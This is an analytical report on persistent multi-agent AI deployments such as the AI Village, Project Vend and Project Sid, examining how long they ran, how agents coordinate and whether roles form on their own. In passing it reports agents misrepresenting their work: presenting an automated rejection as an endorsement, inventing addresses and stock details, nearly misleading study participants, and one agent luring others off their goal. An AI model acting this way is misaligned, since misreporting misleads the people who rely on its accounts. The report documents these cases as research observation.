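# What long-running AI agent deployments show about cooperation

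## What are persistent agent deployments, and how long have they run?

A persistent agent deployment is a set of AI agents that operators keep running in the same environment, with memory that carries over between sessions. The best known is the AI Village (at first the Agent Village), where language models from competing companies have shared a group chat since April 2025, each with its own computer and internet access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran another, a small office shop called Project Vend. Researchers study these deployments to learn how AI agents work together, or fail to, when they aren't reset after each task.

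The quoted lengths of these deployments are hard to compare. The Village is twenty months old, but its agents are off at night and at weekends, and until July 2026 they rarely kept one task for longer than a month. Project Sid, a society of agents inside the video game Minecraft, is usually mentioned alongside the other two, but its longest published run lasted a little over four hours.

### Agents, scaffolds and memory

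A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop where the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model before it chooses again. The word "agent" has no settled definition, but according to the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, definitions tend to stress autonomy, goal-directedness and the ability to complete long, complex tasks.

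A model's scaffold is the software around it, including the prompts it receives, the tools it can use, its memory and the rules for taking turns. Two agents that share a model can behave differently in different scaffolds, so a result from one deployment is always about the model and its scaffold together.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Everything the agent acts on has to fit in that window, from its instructions to the latest message from a colleague. After some hours of work, the record of what the agent has done no longer fits, and part of it has to be removed. Agents therefore usually keep a memory file of notes for later sessions, which they shorten when it grows too long. When an agent has "been running for a year", only this file and whatever the agent has left on its computer and online have lasted the year. The model starts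 each session with no record of earlier ones except what the scaffold puts in its context window.

This report distinguishes coordination from cooperation, though people often use the words interchangeably. Coordination means fitting actions together when agents share a goal. Twelve agents adding entries to one shared file have a coordination problem, because they all need the file intact and any of them can accidentally overwrite the others' work. Cooperation means acting for joint benefit when an agent could better achieve its own goal by doing otherwise. In the summer of 2025, the Village agents each ran a merchandise store and competed to make the most profit, so an agent that helped a rival list its products reduced its own chance of winning. (Goals here are only those that people have set for the agents.) Most Village goals are collaborative, so the Village provides much more evidence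 about coordination than about cooperation. Agents in a group may also develop role specialization, taking on different kinds of work and keeping to them, which can make coordination easier without involving cooperation in this strict sense.

Most tests of agents take place in short sandboxes, closed environments that the experimenter resets after minutes, hours or a fixed number of rounds. The experimenter can repeat a run many times and can carry out an ablation, a comparison run with one component removed, such as the memory, to see what that component does. But a short sandbox cannot show effects that develop slowly. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, compare most agent evaluations to exams, with one discrete task, a clean environment and a score within minutes or hours. They argue that the things an operator should worry about, such as gradual drift in behaviour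 or agents' influence on one another, show up only over weeks to months.

AI Digest, the charitable research project behind the Village, had a more practical motive. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that standard benchmarks measure whether a model can solve a coding problem or answer a factual question, but not what an agent does with a computer, an internet connection and an instruction like "raise money for charity". Observing agents in this open-ended setting means giving up experimental control. Tekofsky describes the events of the Village as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often or why. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the project's daily runs, likens the Village to a field site.

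### How the AI Village works

The Village opened with four agents on 2 April 2025 (AI Digest's FAQ gives 1 April). A week later, Binksmith reported in *Introducing the AI Village* that each agent had its own computer, and that they shared a group chat and had been told to raise as much money for charity as they could. The basic setup has not changed much since then, though the number of agents has changed a great deal.

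Each agent has a Linux computer, a Google account and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. At every turn, the Village server sends the model a prompt. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the prompt contains a description of the agent's situation and tools, the current goal, the agent's memory file, recent chat messages, and the agent's latest actions with the thoughts that accompanied them. The model answers in a fixed format by picking one tool, such as typing text, clicking at specific coordinates or sending a message to the other agents. The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt that includes the screenshot.

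After about 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to consolidate its memory. The agent writes down what it wants to keep from its current context, the scaffold appends this to the memory file, and a new session starts from the updated file. Once the file passes a certain length, the agent has to rewrite it to be shorter. AI Digest rejects extremely short rewrites, because a careless one could erase most of the agent's memory. The old notes stay in the file when the agent gets a new goal.

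Agents still lose information. An agent that notices a gap can ask a search tool about a range of past dates, and another AI reads the chat transcript for those dates and answers. This doesn't help when the agent doesn't notice the gap. Binksmith mentions agents that drop any mention of their Twitter account from their notes and never tweet again.

People mostly leave the agents alone. In the first half of 2026, AI Digest usually set a new goal each Monday, and its staff then sent perhaps one to four steering messages over the rest of the week. Until the summer of 2025, any viewer could write in the chat, and viewers got the agents unstuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. Agents now need staff approval before they contact anyone who has not written to them first. AI Digest also usually divides the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading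 developer and one for the other agents, so that stronger models can work without distraction from weaker ones.

To test whether the scaffold was holding the agents back, AI Digest added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and ran it in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Over four months, the staff noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. This is reassuring, but it is an informal impression from one pair of agents.

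The Village's agents at first ran for two hours a day. AI Digest's timeline of the project dates the move to three hours to 18 July 2025 and the move to four hours to 22 October. The change to eight hours came between 22 June 2026, when a one-day goal still took four hours, and 3 July, when a post gave the schedule as nine to five, Pacific time. The number of agents grew from four to seven in the summer of 2025, to 11 by the end of that year, and past 15 by June 2026, when the project cost about $10,000 a month in computing and infrastructure. Kozobarich counts 27 agents running eight hours a day.

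The number may well be higher now. AI Digest records about ten arrivals in September and October 2026, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot. The Village was still running in late November, when its agents were working on a census of the world's AI agents, a goal they started on 11 November.

### The other deployments

Anthropic ran Project Vend with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, to see whether a model could run a small shop for weeks with real stock and customers. The first phase, in 2025, lasted about a month and had a single agent, so it can show how one agent performs over time but not how agents work together. The second phase lasted several months and had three agents, after Anthropic added a manager and a colleague for the shopkeeper.

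The start-up Altera built Project Sid in 2024 to find out whether large groups of agents would develop features of a society, such as occupations and rules. Its published runs lasted between 20 minutes and a little over four hours, so it is a short sandbox by the definitions above. The runs can seem longer when measured in game time, because a Minecraft day lasts only 20 minutes. Akkil and colleagues list the project's horizon as both four hours of real time and 12 in-game days, which are the same length.

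Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI built Emergence World, a platform for measuring slow changes in agent societies. In 2026 they used it to run five simulated towns in parallel for 15 days. The towns had the same roles and rules, but their inhabitants ran on different language models. The paper describes the 15 days as real time in some places and simulated time in others. Real time seems more likely, since the towns keep New York hours and take in live weather and news. If the towns did run around the clock in real time, each was active for about 360 hours.

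The longest documented single case outside the Village is much smaller in scale. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes how one preventive medicine researcher worked with one main agent for 306 days, from 31 January to 2 December 2026. The agent had lasting memory, a working directory, tools, scheduled jobs and a set of specialized roles. It helped with manuscripts, teaching material, research software and administration. Alzahrani wanted to know whether a researcher and an agent could return to the same projects over months and recover earlier decisions. The logs show activity on 280 of those days.

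The logs contain only timestamps, so the number of hours that amounts to depends on how much of the time between events is counted as work. Alzahrani's main rule adds up every gap no longer than a threshold and ignores longer ones. A second rule also counts each longer gap as one threshold's worth of time. For events at 9:00, 9:10 and 10:00 and a 30-minute threshold, the first rule gives 10 minutes and the second gives 40. On the real logs, the first rule gives 1,679 hours with a 30-minute threshold and 2,674 with a 60-minute one, while the second gives 2,582 and 3,364. The highest estimate is about twice the lowest. None of the four measures human effort, because scheduled jobs also leave timestamps.

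The case is good evidence that an agent's notes can stay in use for most of a year. The memory folder grew from 502 files in May to 1,627 in December. From May onward, the logs recorded 694 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and 90.5 percent of these were cache reads, meaning the model reused context that the provider had stored from earlier calls.

The case is weaker evidence about what the agent achieved. Alzahrani searched 2,444 dated sections of the notes for words such as "created" or "published" and found them in 1,106. A second list, with words like "failed", "corrected" and "verification", matched 1,340. Matches on the second list fell from 9.3 per active day in the months to May to 2.5 afterwards. There may have been fewer problems or less diligent note-taking, and the data don't show which. There was no control period, and Alzahrani designed, used and evaluated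 the system. The case also provides little evidence about groups of agents. The system had 18 role directories by December, but these describe available roles, and the logs don't show which of them ran on a given day.

### Four measures of length

The question of how long a deployment ran involves four separate quantities. The calendar span is the time from its first day to its last, including the hours when the agents are switched off. Active hours count only the time when the agents are running. The length of a single goal limits how long any one joint project can have lasted, and the number of agents determines whether an agent had others to work with.

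| Deployment | Calendar span | Active hours | Length of a single goal | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Since April 2025, still running in late November 2026 | About 2,040 for one long-serving agent | 20 to 80 hours in 2025; usually a week (20 hours) in early 2026; four months from July 2026 | 4 at the start, 27 in 2026 |
| Project Vend, phase one | About a month | Not reported | The whole phase | 1 |
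| Project Vend, phase two | Several months | Not reported | The whole phase | 3 |
| Project Sid | Less than a day per run | 20 minutes to just over 4 hours | At most the length of the run | From 10 to more than 1,000 |
| Emergence World | 15 days | About 360 per town, if in continuous real time | No single task; the towns ran for 15 days | Five separate populations, with a list of ten roles |
| Alzahrani's research agent | 306 days | 1,679 to 3,364, depending on the rule | No single goal | 1 main agent |

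The deployments rank differently depending on the measure. Sid has by far the most agents and the shortest runs. The Village has the longest span, but an agent in Vend's second phase kept to one job for longer than any Village agent did in 2025. Alzahrani's agent may have run for more hours than any Village agent, but it had no comparable group of agents around it.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the Village on 24 April 2025. Around 21 November 2026, 576 days later, AI Digest's activity page for the model, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, showed 2,038 active hours, 358,414 computer actions and "419 days" in the Village. The page most likely counts only the days on which the Village ran, since the period contains 412 weekdays and the Village also ran on some weekends in its first weeks. The active hours add up to about 85 full days, so the agent was running for roughly 15 percent of the period.

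Other published counts seem inconsistent with this one. *Saving Gemini*, AI Village's post of 3 July 2026, reports more than 1,427 hours for the same agent. The November figure is only 611 hours higher, although the 100 weekdays in between should have added 800 hours at eight hours a day. A machine-written summary from AI Digest gives 928 hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was in the village from the start until February 2026.

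These counts can be checked against the Village's timetable. The goals on its timeline add up to about 490 hours by mid-November 2025, after which the agents ran for four hours per weekday until late June 2026 and eight from then on. That implies about 760 hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,130 by early July and 1,930 by 21 November. The published counts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Gemini 2.5 Pro in July are 20 to 25 percent higher than these estimates, while the November count is only about 5 percent higher. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists 1,166 hours for a model that joined in March 2026, about 9 percent more than the timetable implies. AI Digest may have changed what it counts as an active hour, though this is a guess. A figure of about 2,000 hours for the longest-serving agents seems safe.

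Larger totals, such as the "thousands of hours" of records in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, combine the output of all the agents. The dataset covers 31 agents and about 1.14 million computer turns by July 2026. Despite the name, the "agent hours" on the timeline measure only how long a goal ran, however many agents worked on it. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) lists 20 agent hours for a goal that ran four hours a day from Monday to Friday.

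According to Gemini 2.5 Pro's page, the scaffold has split those 2,000 hours into 10,281 computer sessions. They average 35 actions and about 12 minutes each, which is close to what one would expect from the 40-action rule. Any continuity the agent has had since April 2025 depends on notes, and it has had to resume work from them thousands of times.

The Village's long calendar span is least informative about sustained joint work, for which the length of each goal matters most. Tekofsky gives 20 to 80 hours for each of the 16 goals of 2025, but the timeline lists several at 15 hours. The longest, designing a benchmark for open-ended tasks, took 79. In 2026 a goal typically filled one working week, or 20 hours, though AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) records one that took an afternoon.

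The next goal period was much longer. It ran from 6 July to 6 November 2026, about 720 hours on the eight-hour schedule, although notes in Gemini 3.1 Pro's memory file give its planned length as two to five weeks. According to AI Digest, the twenty-two agents each started with a different goal, such as writing a web serial or selling merchandise, and any work they did together served these separate tasks. The agents then shared a project again, a census of AI agents, and had spent about 64 hours on it by 20 November.

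## Can agents keep a shared project going for weeks?

The Village agents can keep a joint project going for a month or more, and several of their projects have produced real results, such as money for charity or an audience in a park. In 2025 they depended on people to achieve those results. It is much less clear whether they also depended on each other, because AI Digest found that a single agent usually did about as well as the whole group.

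### The joint projects of 2025

In the opening fundraiser, the four agents chose Helen Keller International as their charity on the first day and later added the Malaria Consortium. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,481 for the first and $503 for the second. They tried to divide the social media platforms among themselves. OpenAI's o1 took Reddit and was building a reputation through comments when Reddit suspended it as a bot. Its replacement, o3, made images for the campaign. In practice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, sent out a press release, ran the only lasting social media campaign and raised most of the money. The agents also duplicated each other's tracking of donations.

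People helped the agents throughout. Staff had to urge them to stop writing documents and progress trackers. Viewers gave advice in the chat, though they also asked for games and Spanish maths tutoring. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors by email, a person had to point out that it had made up the address.

The agents then set themselves the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June 2025, after 33 days in which the agents had run for about 48 hours in total. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* credits the agents with the interactive story, the slides, the website, the sign-up form and the feedback survey. During the performance, the audience voted on what should happen next in the story, and Claude Opus 4 rewrote a faulty slide while they waited.

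The day-by-day account in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) shows much more clearly how much of the work humans did. A language model writes these timeline accounts, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors. The agents spent weeks on venues that needed permits or cost thousands of dollars, and lost hours to a contact list that never existed. Eight days before the event, a staff member told them to forget about venues, pick a public park and concentrate on getting people to come. Their sign-up links kept failing because they retyped long web addresses from memory, until viewers taught them to copy and paste. A volunteer agreed to host the event with about two days to go. Each of these interventions came when the project was stuck, so the event is poor evidence of what the agents could have organized alone.

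In September, with the chat now closed to viewers, the agents designed a study of how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. The design had 18 experimental conditions and needed 126 participants, seven per condition. AI Digest's *Research Robots* reports that the agents recruited 39 in 30 hours over two weeks. They planned to assign participants to conditions using the last digit of their birth year, which the survey asked for, but AI Digest reports that they never implemented the assignment. They discovered this when they exported the data. With nobody assigned to any condition, the agents had no groups to compare, a more basic flaw than the missing control condition described in AI Digest's review of the year. Staff also had to stop the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

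In October the goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. In three days the agents built a benefits screener, a website for checking which assistance a person might qualify for. They emailed more than 50 charities about it. AI Digest reports no replies, while Kozobarich mentions a polite and probably automated rejection, which the agents later presented as an endorsement. They spent their final day trying and failing to fix a two-space indentation error on GitHub, and AI Digest records no real-world impact.

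The agents were already fairly good at making things but bad at getting anyone to use them. For the first two projects, some of the audience had come from the public chat.

### The Doctors Without Borders fundraiser

In April 2026, AI Digest repeated the fundraising goal with newer models, this time without viewers in the chat. The agents chose a target of $5,000 for Doctors Without Borders, and Claude Opus 4.6 set up the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026). Donations went straight to the charity, so the agents never handled the money.

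The agents described themselves as a team of 12 in AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, a post on the programmers' site Dev.to, but fewer were working on the campaign. From mid-April at the latest, the agents in the second chat room were busy with a role-playing game, and Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did most of the campaign work. Claude Opus 4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 joined them on 22 April, near the end.

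As in 2025, the agents divided the work largely by outlet. GPT-5.4 ran the Twitter and YouTube accounts, Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a message board used by AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro posted updates on the Effective Altruism Forum. They kept much better track of donations than their predecessors had. They published the running total in a file that other software could read and checked it against live data from two donation platforms. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported $115 from three donors on 7 April. Two days later the total was $205 from five donors, and by 14 April it was about $300.

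They were much less careful about the figure they were trying to beat. Relying on a page left by an earlier agent, they believed the 2025 campaign had raised $232, and they celebrated passing that amount. On 14 April a staff member told them the real total was $1,984. None of the four had been in the Village in 2025, but GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history during their campaign, so they could have found the correct figure.

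The agents kept working after the correction. By the end, according to AI Digest, the campaign site had 29 pages, and the agents had also made two videos, a trivia quiz, a memory game about medical supplies, guides to employers' matching schemes and a poem that would unlock once donations reached $500. A human supporter known as Minuteandone tested much of this for them. Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which GPT-5.4 had assumed was impossible. Minuteandone also reported that links under the videos were cut off and objected that the thank-you letter generator was misleading. The agents fixed such problems quickly but relied on an outsider to find them.

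The agents worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, so they emphasized official donation links and public receipts, under the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians." Kozobarich, an observer, had the impression that they put more work into building and promoting these checks than into reaching potential donors. Outreach was difficult, because the agents needed approval before contacting strangers and a new tool for requesting it lost every request they made on its first day. But nobody had shown that distrust was keeping donors away, and the checks could do little to attract people who had never heard of the campaign.

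The campaign raised $510 from 17 donors, a tenth of its target and about a quarter of the 2025 total. The donation page shows $505, and the other $5 may have come through the charity's platform, which the agents were also tracking. Several donors left messages congratulating the agents on their anniversary. One donation came from another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and the person it worked for, who had met the Village agents during an earlier goal. The campaign seems to have reached mostly people who already liked the Village.

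### Why did more capable agents raise less?

In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) says the agents raised less in 2026 than in 2025 mainly because fewer people were following along. Viewers were the main source of donations in 2025, when they could talk to the agents and help them. By 2026 they couldn't write in the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer much of a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, having just spent a week contacting agents outside the Village. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

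This explanation is plausible, and the donors' messages fit it. But the two campaigns also differed in their charities, their teams and their rules on outreach, and the totals are so small that one more gift of $1,500 would have put the 2026 agents ahead.

A useful first test would be to run the 2025 models again under the 2026 conditions. If they also raised a few hundred dollars or less, the drop would have little to do with the models. To measure the effect of the chat, AI Digest would need to run several campaigns with the same models and open the chat to viewers in a randomly chosen half. Each campaign would need its own audience so that they don't compete for the same fans. Novelty is harder to vary, though the agents could run matched campaigns among people who had followed the Village and people who had never heard of it. Asking donors how they found the page would be simpler and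 would also help. Tekofsky accepts that the original can't be neatly repeated, because the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened.

Money raised is a bad measure of how well agents work together. The 2026 team raised less even though it tracked its donations better, produced far more and responded faster to criticism.

### Do newer models stay with a goal for longer?

AI Digest saw a marked improvement during 2025. Early that year, Tekofsky writes, agents often got stuck or distracted within minutes or hours. o3 regularly dropped its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted for days as if it were trapped, when it was mostly misclicking. Their successors at the end of the year, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not show these problems. Claude Opus 4.5 also worked about twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It finished 15 games to Sonnet's 8 in a chess tournament,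 and 18 exhibits to Sonnet's 8 for a digital museum. The newer agents still tended to become less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

The comparison is informal. The Village has one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so a habit may come from the model or from the notes it has been reading for months. GPT-5.2 had also been there for less than three months when the review appeared, so it had had far less time to go wrong than o3, which arrived in April. Older agents could also still disrupt the group after newer ones joined. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a LessWrong post about the Village in late 2025, describes a week when the goal was to start a blog on Substack but several agents were debugging software for o3. The post reports that, according to someone in the project's Discord channel for spectators, o3 had somehow lured the others into helping.

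By the summer of 2026 the agents could build things together much faster. In June, GPT-5.5 proposed a set of free first-aid guides, Claude Opus 4.8 built the first version, and it was online within eleven minutes. The team expanded it to 14 topics in a week. When a staff member told the agents to keep reassessing whether their approach was working, AI Digest reports that those on the project all said their measured reach was about zero. The benefits screener had the same problem eight months earlier.

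The four-month goal period that began in July shows that agents can now persist for months. A staff member moved Claude Opus 5 from word puzzles to mathematics in late July, and by 6 November it had disproved about 480 conjectures and publicly withdrawn 15 mistaken results. This was mainly one agent's project, with others checking the results.

The longest collaboration lasted four months. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote fiction and Claude Opus 4.8 published it, and they kept those roles throughout. They began with a science-fiction serial in July, moved through several others, and ended in November with a book of more than 4,600 poems. Gemini's tools kept losing or duplicating chapters, and Opus 4.8 kept checking for gaps and repairing them. On the last day, Opus 4.8 was still asking which of several duplicate poems was the right version.

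Gemini 2.5 Pro is the same model that despaired in 2025, so a newer generation of model can't explain its output from July 2026 onwards. As recently as June, it had spent a week investigating its environment, which it believed was hostile, when its goal was to finish video games. From July it had a different kind of task and a capable partner to handle its technical trouble, and either may have mattered more than anything about the model. This makes it harder to credit the gains of late 2025 to the models alone.

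In early 2025, the question was whether an agent would still be working on its goal after a few hours. Now an agent may work for months without anyone being able to say what its latest work is for. In August, a staff member asked every agent to check whether its work still served its goal. AI Digest found that by November many agents were either waiting for something to trigger them or repeating a fixed routine. Gemini 3.8 Flash had logged more than 54,000 "jobs", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had made 122,729 pages about animal welfare.

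### Did the group add anything?

All of these projects came from a group, so they can't show what the agents gained by working together without a comparison to one agent with the same goal. AI Digest has tested lone agents in what Tekofsky calls "a few experiments", and reports that they were typically about as effective as the whole Village. Tekofsky doesn't give the exact number of runs, the goals, the models or the measure of effectiveness.

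Even in this vague form, the finding matters more than the achievements. If one of the eleven agents running at the end of 2025 could have produced the same results, the other ten only added computing costs. The first fundraiser fits this reading, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the money while the other agents wrote documents that went unused. In that case, the $2,000 would mostly be evidence about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the people who watched it, rather than evidence that agents cooperate well or even coordinate well.

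One agent can also tie with many when the benefits and losses of having more agents cancel out. Every agent lost more than eight hours to the false contact list, while a lone agent would have lost that time only if it had made the same mistake itself. But when the agents competed to complete the most games, they told each other which games they were beating, and those who copied these choices scored higher. When AI Digest repeated that goal without the shared chat, the agents stuck with whichever game they found first. This is close to an ablation of communication, though Tekofsky gives no scores for it and the goal was competitive.

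Separating these effects would take at least three versions of the same goal: one agent alone, several agents working separately, and several agents with a shared chat. Comparing the last two would show what communication adds. The lone agent should also get a run with as many total hours as the group, because eleven agents can try more things than one. Each version would need several runs, because one donor or one broken link can greatly change the result.

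The case for using a group of agents looks better in 2026, mainly because the agents have become good at finding each other's mistakes. In June, Kimi K2.6 proposed publishing the first-aid guides in Spanish, French and Hindi, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the "translations" were the English text with a language label in front. While preparing for an event the same month, Claude Fable 5 tested the materials as a shy guest with no technical knowledge. It found out-of-date times on the schedule and a station where visitors would get stuck, and the agents fixed the problems that day, AI Digest reports. Viewers had done this kind of testing a year earlier. In early July, the agents planned a festival for a fictional print studio as an exercise. They split the work into five parts and caught Gemini 3.5 Flash inventing a street address, a contact email and a supplier's stock, according to AI Digest.

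The mathematical work gives the clearest example. In late October, four agents ran the program that checked one of Opus 5's results and found nothing wrong, but two others read the code and found two defects. On the final day, GPT-6.1 Terra noticed within two minutes that a script behind a new result never checked whether one of its components had finished properly, and then reran the whole computation. Models from different companies may be useful to each other because they overlook different things. But a single agent can also reread its own work in a fresh session. The single-agent runs that Tekofsky describes predate these cases, so they can't show whether Opus 5 would have found the same errors alone.

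## Do agents settle into different roles without being told to?

A group of agents can do more than a single agent if its members do different kinds of work. Designers assigned the roles in Anthropic's shop and in Emergence World's towns, so neither can show whether roles form without instruction. In Project Sid, Altera put identical agents in a Minecraft village, and they became farmers, miners and guards. This is only partial evidence that roles form on their own, because the runs lasted just 20 minutes and the agents' prompts contributed a good deal to the roles. In the Village, some differences between agents have lasted for months, but most are habits tied to the model each agent runs on, and they often get in the way of the goal.

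### How Project Sid's agents work

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), the scaffold that Altera built for its agents. PIANO runs ten modules at the same time, including ones for memory, goals, speech and physical skills. An agent in the game may have to answer a neighbour or escape a threat while it is still planning, and the usual loop of one action at a time is too slow for that. The modules run at different speeds and share information by reading and writing a common record of the agent's state.

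Modules that run separately can contradict each other. In the paper's example, one agent asks another, Abby, for a pickaxe. Abby replies "Sure thing!" through its speech module, but its action module sends it exploring, and the first agent then tries to mine with a pickaxe it doesn't have. To prevent this, a single module called the Cognitive Controller makes all the high-level decisions. It receives only some of the information in the common record, and it sends each decision to the other modules so that the agent's words match its actions. Designers can also shape an agent's behaviour by choosing which information reaches the controller. For instance, they can make an agent sociable by always letting social information through.

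Much of that social information comes from the social awareness module, which helps the agent build profiles of what other agents want and are doing. Altera tested the social modules with 50 agents over more than four hours, comparing how likeable each agent's assigned traits made it with how likeable the other agents judged it to be. For agents with at least five acquaintances, the correlation was 0.81 with the modules and 0.62 without them. A one-point difference in actual likeability changed the other agents' ratings by 0.37 points with the modules and 0.16 without. So the modules seem to improve an ability to judge others that the language model already has.

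### The specialization experiment

To study roles, Ahn and colleagues put 30 agents in one village for 20 minutes. The agents all had the same personality (they preferred to work alone but told others what they were doing) and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, each agent set itself a "social goal", such as mining oak planks for a shelter, based partly on its profiles of the others. After the run, GPT-4o read each agent's goals in rolling sets of five and inferred a role from them. They ran three simulations for each condition.

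The agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most kept the same role over time. Without the social awareness module, their roles became more alike and kept changing. Roles also depended on the community's goal. Villages with a military goal had scouts and strategists, while those with an artistic goal had curators and collectors. The agents' actions in the game mostly matched their roles. Farmers gathered seeds, artists picked flowers and guards crafted fences.

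The paper measures the variety of roles in a village by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents in a given role and the sum runs over all roles. If all 30 agents are farmers, p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits. If there are six roles with five agents each, every p is 1/6, and the entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Entropy depends on how evenly agents are spread across roles as well as on the number of roles. A village with 25 farmers and one agent in each of five other roles also has six roles, but its entropy is about 1.04 bits.

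Entropy doesn't measure whether agents keep their roles. The village with six equal roles would still score 2.58 if all its agents swapped jobs every minute. The paper also plots each agent's role over time and describes the roles as "largely persistent", but doesn't quantify this.

### How much of the result came from the set-up?

Nobody told any agent to become a farmer, or to choose work that its neighbours weren't doing. But every agent started with the same locations in its memory: farmland, a pasture with sheep and pigs, an oak forest, a cave full of coal, iron and diamonds, and a village square with a market and town hall. Farming and mining are obvious choices for an agent whose goal is to help its village and whose memory includes a farm and a mine. The locations can't explain everything, because the military and artistic villages had the same ones. The difference in roles there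 seems to have come from the wording of the goal.

The prompt also encouraged agents to keep their roles. Each time an agent reconsidered its goal, the prompt included its current goal and told it to "Keep the same subgoal" unless it had none or had already accomplished it. A goal such as ensuring a stable food supply is never clearly accomplished. The paper's example of a persistent farmer is almost the same sentence about the food supply five times in a row. The prompt also told agents not to become builders, though builders still appear in the paper's analysis of actions.

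The role labels are also uncertain. GPT-4o classed one agent as an engineer because its goal was to develop "advanced farming techniques", and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that "farmer" would also have been correct. Such choices can make the roles look more varied than they are. If all 30 agents were farming and the model called half of them engineers, the entropy would be 1 bit instead of 0. The agents' actions are better evidence because they come from the game itself. However, the researchers scaled the action counts to correct for very common and very rare actions, so the results show which actions were typical of a role but not how much time an agent spent on them.

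The run was also too short to show much about whether roles last. Five goals cover less than a minute, and an agent that farmed throughout the run kept its job for only one Minecraft day.

The ablation is still good evidence of a social effect, since the villages with and without the module had the same locations and goal. But removing the module hides the neighbours' work and also removes text that differs from one agent to the next, and almost any such difference might push identical agents towards different jobs. One way to check would be to give each agent profiles from another village. If the roles still diversified, the agents would not be responding to their actual neighbours. The paper also doesn't report whether villages with more varied roles survived better or produced more, so it is unclear whether specialization was useful.

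Ahn and colleagues note that their agents have no vision and poor spatial reasoning, which makes them bad at building things together, and that they lack innate drives such as survival and curiosity. They add that because the underlying models learned from human writing, the agents can't show how a society would invent its institutions from nothing. This applies to occupations too, since any language model's training data already describes villages with farmers and blacksmiths.

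Their tax-law experiment has a more informative control. Twenty-five agents with assigned occupations lived under a constitution that required them to put 20 percent of their possessions into a community chest at regular intervals. Three other agents campaigned for or against the tax, and amendments passed by vote took effect halfway through the 20-minute run. With anti-tax campaigners, the legal rate fell to between 5 and 10 percent, and the agents' payments fell from 20 percent to 9. When the researchers froze the constitution despite the agents' feedback, payments didn't change. The campaigners therefore seem to have changed behaviour through the law rather than by persuading individual agents to pay less. But they didn't have to work out a new rate, because the published instructions for an anti-tax campaigner already specified that it should be "around 5-10%".

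### What makes roles form and last?

Identical agents seem to need something that sets them apart before they settle into different roles. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied this with a game in which ten agents each pick a number and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the total swings back and forth around the target. Giving each agent a persona, with an occupation and personality traits, produced stable differences between them. For example, some agents consistently guessed lower. When the prompt also asked agents to think about what others might do, their guesses began to complement each other. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) adds that groups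 did better only when their agents both differed from each other and were aligned on the target.

Agents can also take on different roles if they can see what others have done. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, let agents choose their own roles on a long series of business-style tasks. They chose complementary roles when they worked one after another and could see the finished contributions of those before them. When they all chose at once and could see only a history of roles from earlier tasks, they duplicated each other's roles. This fits Project Sid's ablation, where agents that couldn't profile their neighbours did similar things.

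But Dochkina's agents reinvented their roles for every task. Groups of eight came up with 5,006 different role names, and the measure of role stability was therefore close to zero. Stability was high, between 0.75 and 0.91, in a different set-up where agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks that suited them. So agents can divide up a task without developing lasting roles. For a role to last, something has to preserve it, such as a skill profile or the current goal in Project Sid's prompt.

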